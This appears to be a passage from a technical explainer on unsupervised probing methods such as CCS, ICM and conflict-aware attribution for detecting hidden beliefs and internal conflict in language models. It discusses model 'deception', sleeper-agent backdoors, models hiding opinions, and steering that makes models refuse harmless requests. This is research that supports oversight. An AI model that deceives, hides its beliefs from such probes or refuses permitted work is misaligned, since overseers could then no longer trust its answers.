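The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, one for the last word and one for truth:

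| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are cats reptiles? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are cats reptiles? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

The "Yes" texts average (5, 0) and the "No" texts average (−5, 0), so subtracting each group's average from its texts leaves only the number for truth. This works because the right answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. If it were "yes" to both, the averages would be (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and the subtraction would remove the number for truth as well.

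### The loss

CCS then trains a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability $p$ that the text is true. Without labels, training can't reward correct answers. Instead, it minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs, where $x^+$ is the "Yes" text and $x^-$ is the "No" text:

$$L = \big[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small if at least one of them is close to 0.

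Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. CCS then averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ to get 0.85, so its answer is "yes".

Both terms are necessary because a probe that always gives the same output can make either term zero, but not both. Always giving 0.5 makes the first term zero and the second 0.25, while always giving 0 makes the second term zero and the first 1.

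The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, which requires labels. They also describe a way to determine the direction without labels, using statements joined by "and".

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models, all from 2021 or earlier, with ten datasets of questions such as whether a film review is positive. Their averages leave out one model that had already been trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for any bias towards one answer, and logistic regression trained with labels on the same activations gave 83.7%.

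One experiment comes close to a test for conflict. Burns and colleagues began the prompts with incorrectly answered questions to try to get the models to answer incorrectly too. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model was 82.1% without the incorrect examples and 83.8% with them, so the model may still have represented the right answers while giving wrong ones.

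However, the unusual prompt may simply have confused the model without misleading it. Burns and colleagues found that UnifiedQA behaved much the same when the opening questions had correct answers. CCS also did well only on the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that reads the prompt. On the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

They also tried a simpler method that ignores the rule about probabilities. It subtracts one normalised activation in each pair from the other and finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component). This scored 70.1%, only about one point less than CCS, so most of the success came from the contrast pairs and the rule added very little.

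### Why a probe for any feature can reach zero loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that every yes-no feature of a question can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly, so satisfying the loss is not enough to identify a belief.

Take any rule $h$ that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. It could be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise. Now define a probe that gives $h$ to the "Yes" text and $1 - h$ to the "No" text. The two terms of the loss are

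$$\big[\,h - (1 - (1 - h))\,\big]^2 = (h - h)^2 = 0, \qquad \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0$$

The second term is zero because either $h$ or $1 - h$ is 0. The probe's answer is the average of $h$ and $1 - (1 - h)$, which is $h$. So this probe answers "yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?" and gets zero loss on each.

They also proved that, with a small correction to the loss, we can change any probe's answers to any others without changing the loss. We replace $p$ with $1 - p$ for both texts of every question whose answer we want to reverse. In the example above, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The first term stays at 0.01, but the second falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because the original term is small when a probability is near 0 but not when one is near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this asymmetry by using the smallest of $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1 - p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ in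 the second term. The loss is then 0.02 before and after the reversal.

The proofs show that such probes exist, not that training will find them. A linear probe can detect only features that the activations represent linearly, and most arbitrary rules are probably not represented at all. But the loss does not favour truth over the other features that are represented.

### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds using film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Each contrast pair consisted of a review labelled positive and the same review labelled negative. They added an unrelated word to the end of both texts, "Banana" in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" in the other half.

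The label-free methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding the words reduced their accuracy to 50%, which is chance. The top principal component detected "Banana" and "Shed" well instead. CCS was less consistent. Over 50 runs from different random starting weights, a substantial number learned to detect the words perfectly and others did not. Logistic regression with labels still worked, so the activations did represent whether the review was positive.

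It may seem odd that CCS can detect the extra word, since both texts in a pair end with the same one. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest an explanation. Networks often represent combinations of features, so one of the numbers in the activation might depend on both of the last two words:

| | Banana | Shed |
|---|---|---|
| positive | +1 | −1 |
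| negative | −1 | +1 |

This number averages zero over both the "positive" texts and the "negative" texts, so normalisation does not change it. It has opposite signs for the two texts in each pair, as the loss requires. A probe that uses it will classify every "Banana" review as positive and every "Shed" review as negative, or the reverse.

Laurito and colleagues also explain why the loss favours prominent features. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of a pair's two activations along some direction. After normalisation, both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

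$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = E(X^2) + E(Y^2) - 2\,E(XY)$$

The first two terms are large if the activations lie far from zero, which allows the probe to be confident. The last term adds to the variance if $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. The variance is 9 + 9 + 18 = 36 if the positions are always 3 and −3, in either order, and zero if they are always equal. A direction with a low CCS loss therefore tends to have high variance, which explains why the top principal component does nearly as well.

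In general, a label-free search returns whatever feature is salient and fits the constraint. That feature may be truth if nothing else in the data is more salient, or it may be a planted behaviour, which was highly salient in Anthropic's sleeper agents.

### Whose belief does the probe find?

Random words are an artificial distraction, so Farquhar and colleagues tried a more natural one. They described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The label-free methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of classifying the review.

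This failure matters more for detecting conflict. In half of the prompts, Alice's opinion contradicts the review, and in these cases the method returned her opinion when it should have returned the model's own view. If the model had also repeated Alice's opinion in its answer, comparing the method's output with that answer would have shown no conflict.

The probe may not be detecting Alice's opinion itself, since it could succeed by checking whether the last "positive" or "negative" matches the earlier one. T5-FLAN-XXL, which had been trained to follow instructions, was harder to distract, so the authors had to repeat Alice's opinion several times. Laurito and colleagues found a weaker effect in Mistral-7B, where only a few CCS probes learned Alice's opinion. On all three models they tried, they could not reproduce another experiment, in which Alice's opinion was only implied.

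Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter logical constraints would solve the problem. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different people believe, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Burns had earlier suggested that a model would contain only a few features this consistent, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, including features for the views of political groups, cultures and famous people. Nobody has counted them, but even if the list were short, researchers would still have to work out which feature represents the model's own knowledge.

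### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training the probe. They averaged the two activations in each pair, which cancels features with opposite signs in the two texts, including truth, and keeps features the texts share, such as ending in "Banana". They then clustered the pairs by these averages and normalised each cluster separately.

In the table above, "positive" is always +1 in the "Banana" group and "negative" is always −1. Subtracting the group's average for each leaves zero, so the probe can no longer use this number. Information about which answer is true remains as long as each group contains both positive and negative reviews.

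The table gives the accuracies for Mistral-7B, a small open model. In the last two rows, the probes judge whether answers to tricky questions are true. The prompt with a professor begins with instructions to a "Professor Smith" to research each claim carefully and avoid common myths.

| Test | CCS | CCS with clusters | Top component | Top component with clusters | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
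| Random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Prompt with professor | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Clustering recovers much of the accuracy lost to random words but makes no difference in the last two rows. Both prompts use the same questions, so a probe that read the model's knowledge should do equally well on them. The labelled probe does, which shows that the information is available either way, but CCS scores 10 points higher when the prompt mentions a careful professor. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

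### Polarity-Aware CCS

We could check whether what CCS finds behaves like a belief, instead of changing what it finds. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) does this with pairs of opposed statements. One is safe, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and the other is harmful, such as "Women are too emotional to lead". Adding "Yes" or "No" to each statement gives four texts, and a CCS probe assigns a probability to each.

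If the probe reads a coherent belief, "yes" to the safe statement should get about the same probability as "no" to the harmful one. Polar-Consistency (PC) measures how far the probabilities depart from this. With $x$ for the safe statement and $\bar{x}$ for the harmful one, it is

$$\text{PC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(p(x^+) - p(\bar{x}^-)\big)^2 + \big(p(x^-) - p(\bar{x}^+)\big)^2\Big] \cdot s_1 s_2$$

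Here $s_1$ is the sign of $p(x^+) - p(\bar{x}^+)$ and $s_2$ is the sign of $p(\bar{x}^-) - p(x^-)$. If the "Yes" texts favour one statement and the "No" texts favour the other, the signs differ and PC is negative. The best PC score is close to zero, despite the name.

The Contradiction Index (CI) is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

$$\text{CI} = p(x^+)\,p(\bar{x}^+) + p(x^-)\,p(\bar{x}^-)$$

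The first three rows below are invented examples from the paper. The last row follows from the formulas.

| What the probe does | $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | $p(\bar{x}^+)$ | $p(\bar{x}^-)$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts only the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Accepts both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
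| Always gives 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first two rows have nearly the same scores, so neither metric shows which statement the model accepts. A probe that has learned nothing gets an ideal PC of zero, and only its CI of 0.50 shows that it has failed. In the larger models (2 to 9 billion parameters), Sadiekh and colleagues found a median CI of 0.41 in the layers where the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy. This is not far below the 0.50 of a probe with no information.

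They tested 16 models on three datasets. The Mixed dataset has 622 pairs of statements, some differing only by the word "not" and others worded differently. In the Not dataset, all 625 pairs differ by "not". The word appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so its presence is almost useless for telling them apart. The control dataset replaces every "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", so the two statements in a pair no longer contradict each other.

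In the larger models, PC differed by an average of only 0.030 between the Mixed and Not datasets, and CI by 0.073. Replacing "not" with "ttt" changed them by 0.274 and 0.322. This is good evidence that the scores depend on the meaning of "not" and not just on an extra word. But the comparison included only layers where the probe's accuracy was at least 62.5%, and selecting those layers required labels. About half of the layers in the larger models and about a fifth in the smaller ones qualified.

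The control also doesn't show that the probe detects beliefs. A probe for whether a statement is offensive would give opposite answers to the two statements in most pairs, and it would fail when "ttt" replaced "not". Farquhar and colleagues' proof implies that such a probe can have a perfect CCS loss. The Contradiction Index might then be high just because the model can't distinguish the offensive statement from the other one, even if its beliefs don't conflict.

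### Searching for coherent labels

A constraint on pairs is weak because many features satisfy it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) uses a stronger constraint that covers the whole dataset. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model's output probabilities. ICM doesn't read activations, so it isn't itself a signal of internal conflict, but it tests whether more coherence leads to the truth.

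For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; \text{all other examples and labels}\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well the model predicts each label after seeing the others in its prompt. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same maths problem "true". The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

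Mutual predictability also helps ICM tell true from false, a problem that CCS leaves open. Suppose the examples are "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", and the reverse of each. Labeling the first two true and their reverses false is logically consistent, but so is the opposite labeling. The first labeling is easier for the model to predict because it fits what "harmless" means, so ICM scores it higher.

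The search starts with a few examples, typically eight, that have random labels. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an example and give it the label that the model considers most likely, given the labels so far.
2. Resolve any contradictions this causes, choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
3. Keep the change if it raises the score. If the score falls by $d$, keep the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ starts at 10 and gradually decreases.

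At the start, the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 with probability 61%, but once $T$ has fallen to 2, the probability is only 8%. The search can therefore escape from a poor set of labels early on.

Wen and colleagues used the resulting labels to train Llama 3.1 models, an 8-billion-parameter model for maths and a 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks. The table compares their accuracy with that of CCS and of models trained on existing labels. Individual human annotators provided the existing labels for comparing chatbot replies.

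| Task | ICM | Existing labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Comparing chatbot replies | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The comparison with CCS is uneven because ICM retrains the whole model on its labels, while CCS trains only a linear probe. However, CCS had the advantage of using its best layer and the better of its two directions. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it did about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

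Later work makes some of these results less impressive. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues showed that adding a few examples with random labels to the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between an unaided model and one given a prompt full of correct labels. They think examples mainly clarify the task. A simple method that reuses the model's own predictions as examples and removes contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap. When they ran the published ICM code on chatbot replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

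They also found that the consistency rule for common misconceptions leaked the correct labels. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government, and its candidate answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule required these answers to have the same label because all of them are false. If the model recognises one as false, the rule supplies the label for the others. The 90.9% in the table is therefore not a fair measure of how well coherence finds the truth.

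ICM still depends on the concept being salient to the model. Wen and colleagues generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, defined that poem as the better one, and used ICM to label which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model doesn't associate good poetry with the sun.

Coherence also doesn't guarantee that the labels reflect the model's own beliefs. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies ICM to the opinions of people from different countries. On one set of survey questions, ICM's labels led to 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for the real survey answers. The method didn't help with every country, but the overall result supports Farquhar and colleagues' argument. If ICM can find a coherent set of answers for each country, coherence alone isn't enough to tell which set the model believes.

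*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of what guides the search in place of labels. It treats the pretrained model as the best available starting assumption about which answers are likely, and classes the process as semi-supervised. On this view, the search relies on what the model learned from human text, including any common mistakes in it.

### Three challenges for label-free methods

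*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that most earlier tests were too easy because truth was the most salient feature, true and false examples were about equally common, and every question had an answer. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, built datasets without each of these properties and tested a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

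The label-free methods included CCS, the top principal component, and prompts that reuse the model's own predictions. Another probe was trained on labelled statements comparing two numbers, in the hope that it would also work on harder questions. The baselines included asking the model directly and using a probe with random weights. Prompts and probes given correct labels showed what was achievable. Even for the label-free probes, the researchers used labels to choose the layer and to decide which end of the scale meant "true".

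The test of the salience challenge used maths problems that each had one correct and one incorrect solution. When the prompt included a professor's answer, taken at random from one of the two solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra exclamation marks and other punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2. Of these changes, the professor's answer is the closest to an internal conflict, since half the time it contradicts a correct calculation. Cluster normalisation made no appreciable difference to CCS or the top principal component in this test.

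Existing datasets gave similar results. One contains political statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. When the question was whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

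The second challenge was an unbalanced training set. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons, which doesn't use these sequences, reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

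Imbalance is a serious problem for detecting conflict, because real conflicts may be rare and nobody can balance a training set without knowing which cases are conflicts. But it doesn't always hurt performance. When every maths solution in the training set was right, CCS and the top principal component did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected. When every solution was wrong, they did at least as well as with a balanced set, even though subtracting the averages should have removed the information about truth along with the information about the last word. The researchers call this result surprising and don't explain it.

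They then tested two possible remedies, but neither worked reliably. The first was to train a probe on both the CCS loss and labelled easy questions, so that the labels could exclude irrelevant features. The second was to combine the predictions of 128 or 256 probes, in case the most salient feature was wrong but a less salient one was right. Combining principal components avoided the mistake about political leaning, but not the one about toxicity.

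### Claims that have no true label

The third challenge concerns questions that the model can't answer or that have no objective answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims, for example that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method should give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and intermediate scores to the political claims.

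They measured this by the share of the variation in the scores that comes from the maths solutions:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

$G$ is the set of maths scores, $P$ is the set of politics scores, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. If both groups have the same average, and the variance is 9 for maths and 1 for politics, the result is 4.5/5, or 90%. If the two groups have identical scores, it is 50%. Moving the averages 6 apart in the first example reduces the result to 4.5/14, or about 32%, because most of the variance is then between maths and politics.

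Some methods reached an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions, but every method without the correct labels had a relative confidence below 60%. These methods assigned about as much confidence to political values as to arithmetic. A labelled probe did better because its training included political claims with a target of 0.5, but this approach requires someone to identify those claims.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS partly learned to separate maths from politics, a salient difference that has nothing to do with truth. The artificial mixture of the two subjects makes this mistake unusually easy. The prompts that reuse the model's predictions did well on maths but marked all the politically liberal answers as correct, according to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' blog post on the study.

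This overconfidence could cause false alarms when the conflict is between values. Suppose a model gives a balanced reply to a political question, but a label-free method assigns a score of 0.95 to one side. The model may be hiding a firm opinion, or the method may have found a political direction in the model's activations. The score alone can't show which, because these methods also give confident scores to claims that are neither true nor false.

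## Conflict as disagreement between two internal readings

Each side of a conflict is often easier to label than the conflict itself. For example, a benchmark can pair moral questions with the answers a particular ethical theory gives. Researchers can then measure each side separately and define the conflict as the gap between the two measurements. They need no examples labelled "conflict", though they usually need labels for the sides.

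### Influences that cancel

The simplest version looks for opposing influences inside a network. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, give the example of a network that predicts heart attacks. Chest pain raises the risk, but pain that gets worse with breathing suggests a different cause. One neuron, a unit that computes a single number, combines the two symptoms:

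$$y = \max(0,\; 0.9\,x_1 - x_2)$$

Here $x_1$ is 1 if the patient has chest pain and $x_2$ is 1 if breathing makes it worse. With both symptoms, the sum is −0.1, so the output is 0.

Attribution methods divide responsibility for an output among the inputs. Many use the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Here the gradient is zero for both inputs, because after a small change the sum is still negative and the output stays at 0. These methods therefore assign no responsibility to either symptom. A common refinement, averaging the gradient along a straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), gives the same result because the sum is negative along the whole path.

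Removing the inputs gives a different picture. Without $x_2$, the output would be 0.9. Dejl and colleagues say that a set of inputs $C$ counteracts another set $C'$ if

$$\frac{f(\text{all}) - f(\text{without } C)}{f(\text{without } C) - f(\text{without } C \text{ and } C')} < 0$$

The denominator is the change that $C'$ causes by itself, and the numerator is the change from adding $C$ to $C'$. For $x_2$ against $x_1$, the fraction is (0 − 0.9)/(0.9 − 0) = −1, so the two conflict. The size of the conflict is the smaller of the two changes, which is 0.9 here. A conflict-aware attribution gives +0.9 to chest pain and −0.9 to the effect of breathing. The second number is −0.9 rather than −1 because $x_2$ can cancel only the 0.9 that $x_1$ contributed.

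Their method, Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations (CAFE), extends this to a whole network. It carries two totals through every layer, one for influences that push a neuron up and one for influences that push it down. An upward influence that passes through a negative weight moves to the downward total, and vice versa. At each nonlinear step, such as the cut-off at zero in the example, CAFE works out what each total would do alone as well as what they do together. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much of the cancelled influence it keeps. Finally, a backward pass divides the totals among the inputs, which gives each input $i$ a positive score $s_i^+$ and a negative score $s_i^-$. The conflict score for the whole case is

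$$s_{\text{conf}} = \min\Big(\sum_i s_i^+,\; \sum_i s_i^-\Big)$$

If the upward influences add up to 5 and the downward ones to 4, the net effect is 1 and the conflict score is 4. If they add up to 1 and 0, the net effect is still 1, but the conflict score is 0.

Dejl and colleagues tested how this score responds when new data differ from the training data. They trained a network on artificial data with two correlated features that both predicted the answer. The conflict scores rose when they broke the correlation, so that the features could point to different answers, and fell when they removed one feature.

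They also trained a small image network on pairs of handwritten digits, one above the other, both of which predicted the category. They then replaced the lower digit with either a random digit or a picture of clothing. Both changes reduced the network's highest output score, a common measure of confidence, by similar amounts, but only the random digit tended to raise the conflict score. A conflict signal should behave this way, because a random digit is evidence for another category, while clothing isn't evidence for any of the network's categories. The experiments are exploratory, and none of them involves a language model.

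The definition is also very broad. Dejl and colleagues estimate that, in networks trained on tabular data such as credit and medical records, 49% of neurons in simple networks and 30% in transformers are in conflict. They counted inactive neurons with non-zero inputs, which, taken literally, includes neurons whose inputs all lower their activation, so nothing cancels. Even a correct count would mostly show that networks combine evidence for and against an answer, which they must do to predict anything, not that they represent two incompatible answers.

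### Opposing components in language models

Cancellation can hide parts of a language model too. *AtP* (2024) examines a fast, gradient-based estimate of how much each component affects the output. A component can act on the output directly and also through later layers, and if these effects have opposite signs, the estimate can miss the component. Blocking the gradient at one later layer at a time breaks up the cancellation. In two of the worst misses this corrected, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so the indirect effects had cancelled most of it.

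Some studies measure the two sides separately. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) examines prompts that contradict a known fact. A few attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer, strongly favoured the false answer in the prompt. Two others favoured the fact and supplied about 70% of all the opposition to the false answer. But the heads that favoured the fact also attended mainly to the false word. They may work by suppressing that word rather than recalling the fact, so opposition from a component isn't necessarily a sign of stored knowledge.

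*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measures what happens when a prompt forbids a word that the model would otherwise very probably use. The measurements are in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. At layer 27, the feed-forward part pushed towards the forbidden word and attention pushed against it:

| Outcome | Feed-forward | Attention | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
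| The model avoids the word | +9.7 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| The model uses the word | +12.4 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The last column applies the idea behind CAFE's conflict score to these averages. The resulting score is higher when the model obeys than when it fails, so treating a high score as a warning of failure would be backwards.

### Two ethical theories, two probes

A researcher who has a particular conflict in mind can train a labelled probe for each side. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, did this for ethical theories in six open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their main comparison is between deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties, and utilitarianism, which judges them by their consequences. They trained a separate logistic regression for each theory on questions from a benchmark called ETHICS. Both probes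 then read the same activation, 90% of the way through the network, and gave probabilities $p_d$ and $p_u$. The conflict score is

$$C = |p_d - p_u| \times \min(c_d, c_u), \qquad c = 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

The confidence $c$ is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 1 for a probability of 0 or 1. Multiplying by the lower confidence is meant to exclude cases where one probe is merely unsure. These invented cases show how the score behaves:

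| Case | $p_d$ | $p_u$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and opposed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| One probe unsure | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mildly opposed | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Both on the same side | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

In the last row the probes agree on the answer, but the score is higher than for the mild disagreement above it. So low and middling scores are hard to interpret. The score also doesn't show which theory a reply follows, because the labels come from the benchmark and not from the model's replies, as they did in Che and Wu's work.

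To test whether the score is related to behaviour, Xu and colleagues picked scenarios with scores in the top and bottom quarters. Each model answered every scenario ten times, with the randomness of its output increased, and they measured the entropy of its choices, which is zero if all ten are the same. The correlation between conflict score and entropy was 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B.

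These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are modest. The score accounts for 8% to 13% of the variation in entropy (the squared correlations). Leaving out the middle half of the scenarios probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is. The Llama result comes from only 62 scenarios, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.53. Qwen-2.5-7B has the lowest correlation of the three models, although the paper suggests that the effect is weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model.

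The more serious problem is that Xu and colleagues did not control for difficulty. A hard scenario could make the probes disagree and also make the model's choices less stable. This could happen even if the model represented only one relevant quantity, say a number $z$ for how acceptable an action is. Suppose both probes read $z$, but their thresholds are in different places:

$$p_d = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(z+1)}}, \qquad p_u = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(z-1)}}$$

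For a clearly acceptable action with $z = 3$, both probabilities are close to 1 and $C$ is close to 0. For a borderline action with $z = 0$, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, and $C$ is 0.93. The model's choices would also vary most around $z = 0$, so conflict scores and entropy would rise together even though nothing in the model corresponds to two theories. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to compare scenarios where the model's output is equally uncertain.

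The probes have calibration problems. A well-calibrated probe is right about 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 90%. When Xu and colleagues tested probes on questions for other theories, the average gap between confidence and accuracy exceeded 0.4 in some cases, which is like being 95% confident and right 55% of the time. Each ETHICS question belongs to one theory, so at least one of the two probes in a comparison is probably being applied to a kind of question it wasn't trained on. The formula's protection against unsure probes fails if a probe is overconfident.

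Two later checks make the interpretation even more doubtful. The probes' predictions for a scenario correlated only weakly with their predictions for a paraphrase of it. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether the model preferred option A or option B, but didn't make its ethical judgments more accurate. The probes seem to depend heavily on the wording and format of the benchmark.

### Harmfulness and refusal

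*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for two separate readings. The paper covers three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which sometimes refuse harmless requests. A model might refuse such a request because it represents the request as harmful, or because something else triggers the refusal.

They read the residual stream at the last token of the user's request and again at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored other activations by which average was closer:

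$$s(h) = \cos(h,\; \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h,\; \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

In these reference examples, every harmful request is also refused, so they alone can't show which property the score measures. Jayabahu's conversations with allies had the same problem. Here, requests with only one of the two properties show which one the score measures. On average, harmless requests that the model refused scored as harmless at the end of the request, but as refused at the end of the prompt. Harmful requests that the model accepted showed the opposite pattern.

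The difference between the averages at each position also gives a direction for steering. The harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama2. Steering with either one could make Llama3 refuse harmless requests, in up to 94% of cases with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, so the two can't be distinguished by refusals alone.

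The researchers therefore added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No". Steering towards harmfulness changed many answers to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left them at "No".

This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment of a request and that the refusal direction does something different. It's less clear what the refusal direction represents. In this test, "No" is an answer to a question, not a refusal, so the direction may just make negative words more likely.

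A request that scores as harmless at one position and as refused at the other is a plausible case of internal conflict, and we can find such requests without conflict labels. Which requests count as conflicts depends on the threshold between harmless and harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues set it at zero, but they acknowledge that the best threshold may lie elsewhere.

### A probe against the model's own answer

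One of the two readings can be the model's answer. By 2023, researchers knew that probes for truth were often slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and some took this as a sign that models lie. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) examined the disagreements in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models that are now very old. In the paper's example, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, while a probe on its activations favours "no".

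They distinguish three causes of such disagreements:

- Confabulation: the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, but the probe is unsure.
- Heterogeneity: the probe and the answer are each better on different questions, so one is often unsure where the other is confidently right.
- "Deception": the probe is confidently right and the answer is confidently wrong.

Only "deception" resembles lying, because a liar must believe something that contradicts the lie. In confabulation, the probe is unsure, so it provides no evidence of a contrary belief. In heterogeneity, the model's answer is sometimes a better guide than the probe to what the model has learned. Liu, Casper and colleagues keep "deception" in quotation marks because the pattern is necessary but not sufficient for lying, since it doesn't show whether the model intends to mislead.

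Confident contradictions were rare on questions from web searches and science exams. They were common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where the probes also made many errors. GPT-J's direct answers on CREAK were right 50.4% of the time, which is chance, compared with 71.0% for the probe. Liu, Casper and colleagues used a single prompt format for each dataset and think a better one could change the results considerably. On the science questions, the model was right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of their probabilities reached 90.5%. The model's answers must therefore contain some information that this probe misses.

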